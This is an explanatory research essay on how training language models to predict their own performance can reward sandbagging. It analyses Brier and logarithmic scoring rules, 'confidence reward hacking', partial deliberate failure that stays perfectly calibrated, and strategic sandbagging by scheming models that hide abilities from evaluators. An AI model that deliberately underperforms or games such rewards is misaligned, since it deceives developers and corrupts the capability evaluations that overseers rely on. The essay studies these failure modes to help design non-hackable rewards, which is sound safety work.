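# Sandbagging to match low capability self-estimates

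## Why models are trained to predict their own performance, and how that could teach them to fail

Developers sometimes ask a language model to predict its own performance, such as how likely it is to solve a problem or what score it will get on a test. These predictions are called capability self-estimates. Developers can train a model to make better ones by giving a reward (a number that training tries to increase) for estimates that match the result.

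Suppose a model estimates that it has a 30% chance of solving a problem, when it would succeed 90% of the time if it tried. If its grade depends only on how close the estimate is to the result, it gets a better grade by failing than by solving the problem. Training could improve the grade by raising the estimate to 90%, which is what the developer wants, or by leaving the estimate at 30% and making the model fail. High estimates do not create this problem, because the model can only match them by succeeding, which no developer would object to.

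A model that learned to fail in this way would be sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. No one would have asked for this behavior, and the developer might not notice it because the model's estimates of its own performance would look very accurate.

### What developers want from a self-estimate

The most direct use of self-prediction is deciding when to hand a task over. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand et al., 2026) trains models to decide, before attempting a query, whether to solve it themselves or delegate it to a stronger system. A small local model can then answer the queries it can handle and send the rest to a larger model in the cloud. The paper also uses these decisions to select training data, on the reasoning that a model learns most from the queries it would delegate, since they lie near or beyond the limit of its ability.

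Self-estimates matter more as tasks get longer. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, point out that even attempting a long task takes resources, so an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) needs to know when not to start and when to give up. They also mention that a failed step in a cyberattack can expose the attacker, so an agent that can foresee its failures is more useful to a criminal.

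Users also need some warning when an answer is shaky. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give health care and law as fields where a model should convey its uncertainty, and they argue that the usual way of training models to reason works against this. That method uses only a correctness reward, the part of a training reward that depends on getting the task right, regardless of how the model predicted it would do. The reward is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model does better by guessing than by admitting ignorance, which gets 0. Current models mostly overrate themselves, and an obvious remedy is to add a second reward for the accuracy of their self-estimates.

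Self-estimates could also help people plan dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something seriously harmful if it tried. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that developers need these evaluations because strong safeguards are costly and the results show which models need them. Testing takes time and skilled people, so a reliable self-estimate would help evaluators decide where to test most thoroughly.

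The accuracy of a test of this kind depends on elicitation, the prompting, tooling or further training that brings out a model's full ability. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists fine-tuning, optimised prompts, set-ups with several cooperating agents, and whatever tools raise performance most. The effort should match what a plausible attacker could make. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines elicitation by its aim of recovering the model's true level, whether sandbagging or something innocent has lowered it. If a model has learned to fail wherever it predicts failure, its self-estimate and its raw test score will agree, and both will be too low.

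### Calibration and the scores that reward it

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds. For example, it solves about 70% of the problems to which it gives a 70% chance. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Damani and colleagues compute it by sorting answers into ten bins by stated confidence and taking the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. They then average those differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

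Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A model that solves half of all problems and estimates a 50% chance of success on each one is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help in deciding which problems to delegate. A model that always estimates 0% and always fails is also perfectly calibrated. Calibration depends only on how well the estimates match the success rate, so a model can improve it by changing either one.

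To reward individual estimates, developers need a score for each one. The most common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *q* and the outcome *a*, where *a* is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Brier score = (*q* − *a*)²

Lower scores are better, so a training reward uses the score with a minus sign. A model that estimates its chance of success at 30% scores 0.49 if it succeeds and 0.09 if it fails.

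The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score for probability forecasts that is best, on average, when the forecaster states its true belief. If the real chance of success is *p*, the average Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

and this is lowest when *q* equals *p*. For the model that can solve its problem nine times in ten, saying 90% costs 0.09 on average and saying 30% costs 0.45. Other scores share the property, among them the logarithmic score, which charges the forecaster the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened.

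All of this takes *p* as given, but a model that both makes the forecast and does the work can change *p*. If it keeps forecasting 30% and fails every time, its average penalty is 0.09, the same as if it honestly forecast 90% and tried its best. The proper scoring rule rewards the model for accurately reporting its chance of success but doesn't ensure that this chance is high.

For this reason, developers usually add the estimate's reward to a correctness reward. Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from a correctness reward of 1 or 0. They raise the concern that a model might learn to give answers that are certain to be wrong so that it can be certain about them. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) includes an accuracy reward to prevent a similar problem, in which a model earns its confidence reward by giving the same wrong answer every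 time. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) named this behaviour "confidence reward hacking", which they define as answering wrongly on purpose so that a low stated confidence is accurate. Declining to answer also counts if the grader marks it as wrong. They call a reward scheme "non-hackable" if it gives the model no reason to do this, which depends on how the reward for correct answers compares with the reward for accurate confidence.

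### How training turns a score into behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader gives it a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. The model isn't shown correct solutions to copy, so it can learn only from the outputs it produces.

Many of the experiments on self-estimates use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It works by comparison within a group:

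1. The model makes several attempts at the same question (64 in the training run that *DeepSeekMath* describes).
2. A grader gives each attempt a single reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. Every token in an attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one) receives that same advantage. Training makes the tokens of better-than-average attempts more likely and those of worse-than-average attempts less likely.

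The algorithm also limits how much any one update can change the model, and its original version penalizes the model for drifting from an earlier copy. These measures slow the learning of bad behavior but don't prevent it.

The model in the opening case makes ten attempts, states 30% at the start of each, and solves the problem in nine. Its only reward is the negative Brier score, so each success receives −0.49 and the failure receives −0.09, with an average of −0.45. After the division, the advantage is about −0.33 for each success and about +3 for the failure. Training therefore makes the nine sound solutions less likely and every token of the failed attempt more likely, including the steps where the model accidentally went wrong.

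The outcome changes if the model's estimates differ between attempts. If the model had stated 90% in one of the ten attempts and then succeeded, that attempt would have earned −0.01, the best reward in the group, and training would have pushed hardest towards the honest estimate. If it had stated 30% and succeeded in all ten, the rewards would have been identical. *RePO* (2025) notes that, in GRPO generally, identical rewards make the advantages zero, so the model gets no signal from that question. What a model learns therefore depends partly on which combinations of estimate and result occur in its own attempts, and early in training that is partly a matter of luck.

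The underlying problem is that the estimate and the attempt are in the same output and share the same advantage, so the algorithm can't credit them separately. More generally, Yang and colleagues point out that because the same model both assesses and solves, training the assessment can shift the ability being assessed.

### Before the attempt or after the answer

A model makes a pre-attempt estimate before trying a task and reports post-answer confidence after producing an answer. Barkan and colleagues call these "in-advance" and "after-the-fact" confidence, and note that researchers have studied the second far more than the first.

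Getting a true pre-attempt estimate takes some effort, because a model may solve the problem first and then report on its solution. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026), a study of how to route tasks, uses a prompt that tells the model not to solve the problem or compute any intermediate step, and to return only a whole number from 0 to 100 for its chance of success in one direct attempt. Reasoning models are harder to restrain because they work through a problem in a long and sometimes hidden text before they reply. For single-step coding tasks, Barkan and colleagues set the limit on this reasoning to zero.

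Post-answer confidence is easier to arrange. In the training format of Damani and colleagues, the model reasons, gives its answer, analyses how uncertain it is, and then states its confidence. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain* gives a small extra reward for putting the answer before the confidence, so that the model can base its confidence on its answer. On long agent tasks, models can also estimate their performance partway through. Barkan and colleagues ask for a new estimate after every tool call.

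How a model could learn to match a low estimate by failing depends on when it gives the estimate. If it gives the estimate before the attempt, in the same output, it can learn to fit its effort to the number, for example by writing a careless solution after a low estimate. If it reports its confidence after answering, the answer is already fixed, so it would have to learn to give an answer that is surely wrong, perhaps only on problems that look hard, and then report a confidence near zero. If the estimate and the attempt are in separate conversations, the model can't see the estimate during the attempt, so it would have to be consistently bad at the kinds of problem for which it predicts failure. That seems harder to learn, though the reward doesn't rule it out.

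### Underperformance with and without a motive

Sources differ on whether sandbagging has to be "on purpose", as the definition says. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes it as a tendency to underrepresent abilities strategically, where that may be in the model's interests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes any performance below a system's capabilities on evaluations, and mentions the wish to avoid scrutiny only as a possible reason. The essay *the no sandbagging on checkable tasks hypothesis* is looser still, allowing that the behaviour "needn't be intentional", since a model might not know it can do the task.

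The model with the 30% estimate can solve the problem, but it fails because failing earned more reward in the past. It need not have a plan, know that it is in training, or prefer any particular result afterwards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses the term "specification gaming" for the general case, in which a flawed reward gives a system incentives that its designers did not want.

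Strategic sandbagging requires much more of a model, which must hold a view about its situation and act on it. The model has aims of its own and does badly on a test because a good result would hinder them, for instance by bringing tighter restrictions. This is one form of scheming. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) adopts a definition in which a scheming AI behaves as its developers intend when it believes they are training or evaluating it, and pursues its own goals when it believes they are not.

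Taylor and colleagues describe models that may one day hide dangerous abilities strategically, as well as ways developers could cause models to underperform by mistake. One is a shallow attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Another is training that punishes open refusals and leaves the model refusing covertly, by doing the job badly. A reward for accurate self-estimates would be another mistake of this kind.

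A learned habit of matching self-estimates should cause failures wherever the model predicts that it will do badly, in everyday work as well as in tests. Strategic sandbagging should instead appear where the model believes a good score would be dangerous to it. Some cases are harder to classify. A reasoning model might write in its working that it predicted only 30% success and had better get the answer wrong. It would be failing deliberately, but only to get a good grade for accurate prediction.

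Barkan and colleagues observe that, to reach a chosen score below its true ability, a model has to know which questions it can answer. Training that improves self-estimates would supply that knowledge, even if the reward never taught the model to fail.

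## When a reward for accurate self-estimates makes failure pay

A model can deliberately score below its ability but can't reliably score above it, so low estimates are the only ones it can make true at will. Suppose a model averages 80 points on a test, and its score varies by luck with a standard deviation of 4. Its penalty is the squared difference between its predicted and actual scores. If it predicts 80 and does its best, its expected penalty is 16, the lowest it can get while still trying its best. If it predicts 40 and stops once it has 40 points, the penalty is 0. It can't do the same with a prediction of 95, because it has no way to produce the missing points.

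The honest model in this example estimates its own average exactly but still receives a penalty of 16, because the penalty also covers ordinary variation from run to run. Holding back removes that variation. The same happens on a single right-or-wrong task. A model that succeeds with probability *p*, and reports that probability accurately, receives an average Brier penalty of *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, 0.09 when *p* is 0.9, and zero only when success or failure is certain. A model can't guarantee success on most hard tasks, but it can always bring the penalty to zero by predicting failure and then failing deliberately.

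A record of forecasts and results can't show whether an agent failed on purpose. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) has agents forecast success or failure before the outcome is known, then sorts their attempts by forecast and result. It counts a success after a forecast of failure as miscalibrated, and a failure after the same forecast as "calibrated incompetence". An agent that forecast failure and then deliberately failed a task it could have done would therefore move from the miscalibrated group to the calibrated one, and would look the same as an agent that couldn't do the task.

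### Choosing the estimate and the effort together

If the reward is only the negative Brier score, a model with a 60% chance of success that tries its best and honestly states 0.6 earns −0.24 on average. If it instead states 0 and makes sure to fail, it earns 0, the highest reward available. Even with a 99% chance of success, an honest model that tries its best earns about −0.01 on average, which is still less than 0. The logarithmic score has the same flaw, since honest effort at 60% earns about −0.67 on average, while stating 0 and making sure to fail again earns 0.

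Some small losses of effort lower the reward. The honest reward, −*p*(1 − *p*), is lowest when the model has an even chance of success and rises as *p* moves towards 0 or 1. A model that slips from 90% to 85%, and adjusts its estimate to match, drops from −0.09 to about −0.13. It would have to fall below 10% to gain anything. Training that works by small adjustments should therefore push a model that succeeds more than half the time towards greater skill, and a weaker one towards failure. A strong model could still jump straight to failing every time if it happened to produce a complete failure with a stated estimate of 0. Such outputs may not be rare, since "I don't know" with zero confidence is short and easy to produce.

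The incentive exists only if training can change both the estimate and the attempt. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic score as its reward, with no separate reward for correctness. But the model generated each answer first, and training treated that answer as a fixed input and optimized only the confidence estimate that followed. Training therefore could not reinforce the tokens that produced a wrong answer.

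### When the estimate is already on the page

A model that gives a pre-attempt estimate has to live with it during the attempt. Once it has stated *q*, a success earns −(1 − *q*)² and a failure earns −*q*², so success is worth more by

2*q* − 1

which is negative whenever the stated estimate is below one half. The model's ability doesn't appear in this expression. Any model that has stated 0.3 gets a better reward for failing than for succeeding, whether it finds the task hard or trivial. Ability affects only how much the model loses by trying, which for the earlier model with an ability of 0.9 and a stated 0.3 is 0.36 on average (−0.45 against −0.09).

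An inaccurate low estimate is enough to cause this, perhaps one left over from when the model was weaker. The failures could then make the error permanent. Once the model reliably fails after estimating 0.3, its most accurate estimate is 0, and the same reward that produced the failures will train it to lower its estimate to 0. The model then ends up where it would have if it had chosen a zero estimate and no effort from the start.

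### Adding a reward for being right

With the usual correctness reward of 1 or 0 added, and a weight *k* on the Brier penalty, the total for an outcome *a* is

reward = *a* − *k*(*q* − *a*)²

The average reward for honest effort is then *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*). A model that makes sure it fails and states a 0 chance of success still gets 0, so failing gets a higher reward whenever the average for honest effort is negative. The table gives that average at several levels of ability. Its last column uses a logarithmic penalty of weight 1 instead of the Brier penalty.

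| Chance of success when trying | Brier score alone | Correctness, *k* = 1/3 | Correctness, *k* = 1 | Correctness, *k* = 2 | Correctness and log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.23 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

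The correctness reward also changes the comparison for a model that has already stated its estimate. Success now earns 1 − *k*(1 − *q*)² and failure earns −*kq*², so success is worth more by

1 + *k*(2*q* − 1)

This margin is smallest when the stated estimate is 0, where it equals 1 − *k*. If *k* is at most 1, the margin is never negative, so the model never gets a higher reward by failing, whatever estimate it gave.

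At *k* = 1, the weight that Damani and colleagues chose, honest effort earns exactly *p*² and the margin is 2*q*. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive the same reward in a different way, which helps to explain the margin. They imagine users with different tolerances for error, each of whom sets a threshold and sees the answer only if the model's stated confidence reaches it. When the user sees the answer, it earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong. A withheld answer earns an amount that depends only on the threshold. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. A model that states 0 in effect withholds its answer from everyone, so it gets the same reward whether the answer is right or wrong.

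When a model's estimates are very low, right answers earn almost no more than wrong ones, so the reward barely discourages failure, though it doesn't favor it. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) points out that the lowest reward for a right answer is no higher than the highest reward for a wrong one, and suggests that this could make learning depend heavily on the training data. In group-based training, if a model gives an estimate of 0 on every attempt at a question, every attempt earns 0, right or wrong, and the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

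A small penalty for effort would also matter more here than under a plain correctness reward. If a developer deducts 0.01 for the length of a serious attempt, the expected reward for trying at *k* = 1 is *p*² − 0.01, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up on any question it would solve less than 10% of the time. With the same deduction under a plain correctness reward, giving up would be better only on questions it would solve less than 1% of the time.

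Xuan and colleagues restore a margin between right and wrong answers in two ways. The first lowers *k* to 1/3, so that a right answer beats a wrong one by at least 2/3. The second is a new reward that gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, which they say removes the "safe failure" loophole. It weights confidence in right and wrong answers separately. With equal weights, it is the earlier scheme rescaled, with a *k* below 1. With unequal weights, success still earns a higher reward than failure, but honest estimates no longer maximize the expected reward. If the weight for right answers is double the weight for wrong ones, a model with an even chance of success does best by stating two-thirds.

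Raising *k* above 1 brings the original problem back. At *k* = 2, honest effort earns *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative for any ability below one half. A model that would solve a question 30% of the time earns −0.12 by trying and 0 by giving up. Yet if it has already stated 0.3, success still earns more than failure, because failure earns more only when the stated estimate is below one quarter.

The two thresholds differ because a model that chooses its estimate and effort together has more options than one that has already stated its estimate. For any *k* above 1, a model choosing both earns more reward by giving up when its ability is below 1 − 1/*k*. The threshold for an estimate already stated is half that. A developer who checked only whether success earns more reward than failure at the model's current estimates could miss a large part of the problem.

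### What Damani and colleagues proved

Damani and colleagues treat the model as choosing among possible answers, each with its own chance of being right. In Theorem 1, they prove two things about the reward with *k* = 1. For any given answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals that answer's chance of being right. Among answers with accurate confidence, the average reward is highest for the one most likely to be right. The theorem covers deliberate failure, because the model can choose an answer that is certain to be wrong. With accurate confidence, that answer earns 0, and any answer with some chance of being right earns more on average.

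The proof also covers other scoring rules and other sizes of correctness reward. Let *S*(*q*, 1) be the penalty for stating *q* and being right, and *S*(*q*, 0) the penalty for stating *q* and being wrong. At a low stated confidence, being right costs more than being wrong, and the correctness reward has to cover the difference. If that reward is λ (lambda), the condition is

*S*(*q*, 1) − *S*(*q*, 0) ≤ λ for every *q*

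For the Brier score the difference is 1 − 2*q*, which never exceeds 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is just enough.

For the logarithmic score, the difference is the natural logarithm of (1 − *q*)/*q*, which has no upper limit. It is about 4.6 at a stated 1%, 6.9 at 0.1% and 13.8 at one in a million. A larger correctness reward narrows the range of estimates at which failure gets a higher total reward than success, but can't eliminate it. With a correctness reward of 1, that range is every estimate below about 27%. Tan and colleagues calculate that, with this reward, a model free to choose its estimate does best by failing on any question it would solve less than about 65% of the time.

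A bound on the scoring rule guarantees only that some correctness reward is large enough to outweigh the extra penalty for being right, although Damani and colleagues summarise their result as holding for bounded scoring rules. For example, a doubled Brier score is bounded, but a correctness reward of 1 is too small for it. A developer can also make the unbounded logarithmic score safe by ruling out extreme estimates. Tan and colleagues kept the lowest possible confidence at 1/202 and reduced the weight on the logarithmic score to about 0.19, which keeps the extra penalty below 1.

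### The general condition

A correctness reward need not be a fixed amount. Tan and colleagues let it vary with the stated confidence *c*, and describe a reward scheme by two functions: *f*(*c*), the total reward for a correct answer, and *g*(*c*), the total reward for a wrong one. They call a scheme non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- *Interpretability*: *f* rises with confidence and *g* falls, so confidence helps when the answer is right and hurts when it is wrong.
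- *Proper scoring*: for any true chance of success, the average reward is highest when the model states that chance.
- *Best effort*: the average reward for an honest model, *c* · *f*(*c*) + (1 − *c*) · *g*(*c*), rises as its chance of success rises.

The first condition turns out to be redundant, since any scheme that satisfies proper scoring also satisfies it. The third reduces to something simple. Proper scoring requires that a small change in the stated confidence gains nothing when the estimate is honest, which means that *c* · *f*′(*c*) + (1 − *c*) · *g*′(*c*) = 0, where the primes denote rates of change. Those are also the terms that drop out when one works out how quickly the honest reward grows with ability. What remains is

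*f*(*c*) − *g*(*c*)

The honest reward therefore changes with ability at a rate equal to the reward for success minus the reward for failure. If success is rewarded at least as much as failure at every confidence level, more ability never lowers the honest reward, and a model that has already stated an estimate never gains by failing. Because *f* rises with confidence and *g* falls, the difference is smallest at the lowest confidence, so a developer only has to check the condition there.

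Tan and colleagues distinguish a strict version of these conditions from a weak one that allows ties. A plain correctness reward satisfies only the weak version. It never rewards failure, but it gives the model no incentive to report its confidence honestly. The Brier scheme with *k* = 1 satisfies the strict version.

A scheme that gives a reward of *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one also never rewards a wrong answer more than a right one. Its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%, much like the logarithmic score's, but this doesn't encourage deliberate failure. The ordinary logarithmic score does encourage it, because it also has an unlimited penalty for being right after a low estimate.

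Tan and colleagues also show that every scheme that meets the weak conditions is equivalent to a weighted mixture of thresholds like those behind Wu and colleagues' reward, plus fixed rewards for right and wrong answers. The fixed reward for a right answer must be at least as large as the one for a wrong answer.

### Failing part of the time

A model can exploit a hackable scheme by failing on purpose only some of the time. Remark 2 in the paper by Tan and colleagues describes a model that could succeed with probability *c* but would get more reward if its chance of success were some lower number, *p*. The model states *p*, makes a real attempt in a fraction *p*/*c* of cases, and answers with gibberish in the rest. Its success rate is then exactly *p*, so its estimate is honest and perfectly calibrated, and it gets the higher reward.

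With *k* = 2, for example, a model that could solve a question 40% of the time earns −0.08 by trying. If it makes a real attempt only one time in eight, it succeeds 5% of the time, and by stating 5% it earns −0.045. It would do better still by never trying. For any single right-or-wrong question, the reward with an honest estimate is a convex function of the model's success rate, so it is always highest at either full effort or complete failure. Partial failure can still occur as a stage on the way to complete failure.

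The incentive may apply only to some questions, which makes it hard to notice. Suppose a model succeeds in 70% of its attempts at four-fifths of the training questions and 30% of its attempts at the rest, for an overall accuracy of 62%. Training with *k* = 2 might raise its success rate on the easier questions to 85% while the model gives up on the harder ones entirely. Overall accuracy would rise to 68%, and a developer watching that number would see an improvement. Tan and colleagues warn of this possibility, and their experiments, described in a later section, include models whose accuracy fell most on the hardest questions. Early in training, the model might abandon some questions that it would have learned to solve with more practice.

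A developer may want a model to give up in some cases because a wrong guess could do harm. Tan and colleagues offer a recipe for this that starts from a non-hackable scheme and subtracts from each reward its value at a chosen confidence threshold. They present it as a way to control the point below which declining is better than answering, but their own results suggest that it would encourage more declining than intended. Applied to the Brier scheme with *k* = 1 and a threshold of 0.3, the recipe changes the honest reward from *p*² to (*p* − 0.3)². A model with a 45% chance of success would earn about 0.02 by trying. It would earn 0.09 by declining and stating a confidence of 0, because the grader counts declining as a wrong answer. Declining earns more than trying whenever the chance of success is below 0.6, which is twice the intended threshold. The recipe sets the level below which a small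 loss of ability raises the reward, but a model well above that level can still gain from a large loss.

### What the theorems assume

Both sets of proofs concern a model that gives one answer with one confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the *k* = 1 reward to several answers, each with its own confidence, by adding up the correctness rewards but averaging the Brier penalties. With three answers, as in some of the paper's experiments, each correct answer adds 1 to the reward, while its Brier penalty has a weight of 1/3. A right answer is then worth at least 2/3 more than a wrong one in the same position, so deliberate failure doesn't increase the reward here either, and the margin is wider than in the one-answer case.

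The assumption of right-or-wrong grading matters more. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work, and with partial credit the rule that partial failure is never best no longer holds. Suppose the model that averages 80 points earns one unit of reward per point, minus the squared error of its prediction. Honest effort earns 80 − 16 = 64, and stopping at 40 earns 40. But the model could also predict 72 and stop there. It can reach 72 in about 98% of runs, so it would earn nearly 72.

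The best policy in that case is to underperform just enough to make the result predictable. This would be harder for a developer to spot than a drop to zero, but it requires the model to keep track of how many points it has, which it may be unable to do on many tests. A larger reward per point would reduce the incentive to underperform, but developers can't infer how large it should be from the correctness reward in the right-or-wrong theorems.

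The grader must also be reliable. Tan and colleagues assume that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers, and they note that grading errors can distort the confidence a model learns. If a grader rejects a tenth of a model's correct answers, an honest estimate of how often the grader will accept its answers will understate what the model can do, even without sandbagging.

The chance of success in these proofs is less objective than it looks. Damani and colleagues observe that an answer is either right or wrong once a model has written it, and any remaining probability reflects what the model can't work out. A scheme that rewards the answer "most likely to be right" therefore rewards the best answer the model can identify, which may be worse than the best it can produce.

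The theorems compare policies by their average reward and assume that the model ends up with the best one, but actual training may stop well short of it. Under a hackable scheme, a model might never produce the deliberate failures that would increase its reward. Some training runs with the logarithmic score have led to such failures, and others haven't. Under a non-hackable scheme, the proofs rule out a reward for failing, but a model can still lose accuracy for other reasons, such as unstable training or a previously learned habit of giving up. The proofs also apply only to tasks that the reward covers, so they don't establish how a model will behave on tasks it never saw in training.

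## Forecasters who can affect the result, in scoring theory and among people

The theory of proper scoring rules assumes that the forecaster can't affect the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote McCarthy's 1956 paper on such rules, which assumes that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever asks for the forecast and pays for it. This assumption holds for a weather forecaster but not for a model predicting its own work, because the model can affect how well it does that work.

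Some human forecasters can also affect the result they predict. A newspaper that predicts a bank run may frighten depositors into starting one, and a builder who has predicted a late finish can work slowly. Much of the recent theory is about cases like the newspaper's, where a forecast affects the result through its readers. A model that fails on purpose is more like the builder, who affects the result directly, so only some of the theory's findings apply to it.

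### Forecasts that change what readers do

Researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes the outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models a yes-or-no event whose real chance moves towards the forecast. Suppose the chance starts at 30% and moves a quarter of the way to the forecast. An honest forecast of 30% leaves the chance unchanged and has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A forecast of 20% pulls the chance down to 27.5% and has an expected score of 0.205. That forecast is wrong by 7.5 percentage points, but it also makes the event easier to predict, which improves the expected score by more than the error worsens it.

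Chan proves that every strictly proper rule has this flaw unless the original chance is 0, 50% or 100%. Fining the forecaster for misreports that an audit uncovers moves the most profitable forecast closer to the truth, but never all the way. Chan's remedy is to pay the forecaster a fixed amount whatever happens, so that the forecast can affect only the fine. This needs an auditor who can tell what the chance was before the forecast, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a fine on an algorithm. For a model's self-estimates, the auditor would need a separate measurement of what the model can do when it tries.

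In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study how far a score-maximising forecast can stray from the forecaster's beliefs. They call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches those beliefs after it is made. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the score-maximising forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it is at an extreme.

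They also limit the size of the error. Under the Brier score, if moving the forecast by one point moves the real chance by at most *s* points, the best forecast is wrong by at most *s* times its distance from 50%. In the example above, *s* is a quarter and the forecast of 20% is 30 points from 50%, so the limit is 7.5 points, which is exactly the forecaster's error. For yes-or-no events, a principal can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. But such a rule rewards accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast poorly where the reward for accuracy is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

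These limits are little help against sandbagging, because a model that predicts failure and then fails is at a fixed point. The same problem arises in Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate, with average Brier penalties of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The forecasts of 10% and 90% therefore score equally well, and better than 60%, although one makes a bank run unlikely and the other makes it likely.

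The theory of readers applies to a model that writes its estimate first and then fits its effort to the number, since the model is reading its own forecast. For this kind of influence, Oesterheld and colleagues discuss training methods that hold the outcomes fixed while adjusting the prediction, then collect new outcomes and repeat. Under suitable conditions these methods settle on an accurate forecast, and nothing pushes them towards whichever accurate forecast would score best. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' training similarly adjusted only the confidence and left the answer alone. A model trained this way can still settle on an accurate forecast of failure, for instance if it was already failing when training began.

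Boeken and colleagues go after the reward for predictability itself. If a forecaster states *q* and the real chance is *p*, the average Brier penalty splits into two parts:

(*p* − *q*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is the forecaster's error and the second is the unpredictability of the event. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the error. The principal can't observe *p*, but can estimate the error from repeated outcomes. If the share of successes in *n* trials is *s*, the estimate is

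(*s* − *q*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1)

On average this equals the true error, even for a small number of trials.

Boeken and colleagues intended their formula for performative forecasts, but a developer could apply it to repeated attempts at one question. If a model with a 60% chance of success stated 60% and tried its best, its average penalty would be 0, the same as if it predicted failure and failed. Any reward for correct answers, however small, would then make trying the better choice. The formula is less effective at discouraging sandbagging when a model has already stated 30% but could succeed 90% of the time. That model could cut its penalty from 0.36 to 0 by deliberately failing in two-thirds of its attempts, so the reward for correct answers would have to be large enough to outweigh that reduction.

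### Making forecasters compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be right, because a forecast of 90% triggers the care and lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 20% leaves the patient without it and the risk at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is 70%, the highest that does not trigger the extra care, so the patient is left with a 90% risk of dying.

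The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one with the extra care and one without. But an accurate forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.16 if the patient gets the care and 0.09 if not, because the outcome is easier to predict when the risk of death is 90% than when it is 20%. The forecaster can get the lower expected penalty by claiming that the care would raise the risk above 90%. The hospital then withholds the care and never finds out that the claim was false.

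Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters and rewarding each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the hospital towards the more predictable treatment, since that improves everyone's score equally. A forecaster can also gain by telling the truth about the best treatment if the others lie about it. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a state in which no forecaster gains by changing only its own forecasts) the hospital chooses the treatment it would prefer if it knew the facts. In a toy environment, training on this competitive score also removed manipulation that models had already learned.

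Competition between forecasters doesn't prevent sandbagging when each model predicts its own attempt. A model that states 0% and fails still outscores a rival that honestly states 60% and tries. Subtracting the rival's score doesn't remove the incentive to fail, because failing on purpose affects only the failing model's result.

A setup closer to Hudson's would have both models forecast the same attempt, made by one of them. Failing on purpose would then change the outcome on which both are scored. But Hudson's main theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, and the model making the attempt may know something the other doesn't. If it plans to fail and states 0%, while the other expects an honest attempt and states 60%, it wins by 0.36. It gains nothing if the other model predicts the failure, so this kind of competition would work only as well as the second model could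 predict the first one's effort.

### Forecasters who act after forecasting

*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) is about forecasters who can change the result by acting on the world. For example, if a company runs a prediction market on whether a product will launch successfully, an employee who has bet on failure has a reason to sabotage the launch. Shi and colleagues characterise the proper scoring rules that never reward such harmful actions, and call these rules principal-aligned.

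This closely resembles the problem of a model that holds back. On a pass-or-fail task, a scoring rule avoids rewarding sabotage only if success scores at least as high as failure after every possible forecast. Tan and colleagues reached the same condition for models. Shi and colleagues find that, in the worst case, the cost of a principal-aligned rule relative to an ordinary one grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. This cost hardly matters to a developer training one model, because there is only one forecaster and the reward is a number rather than money.

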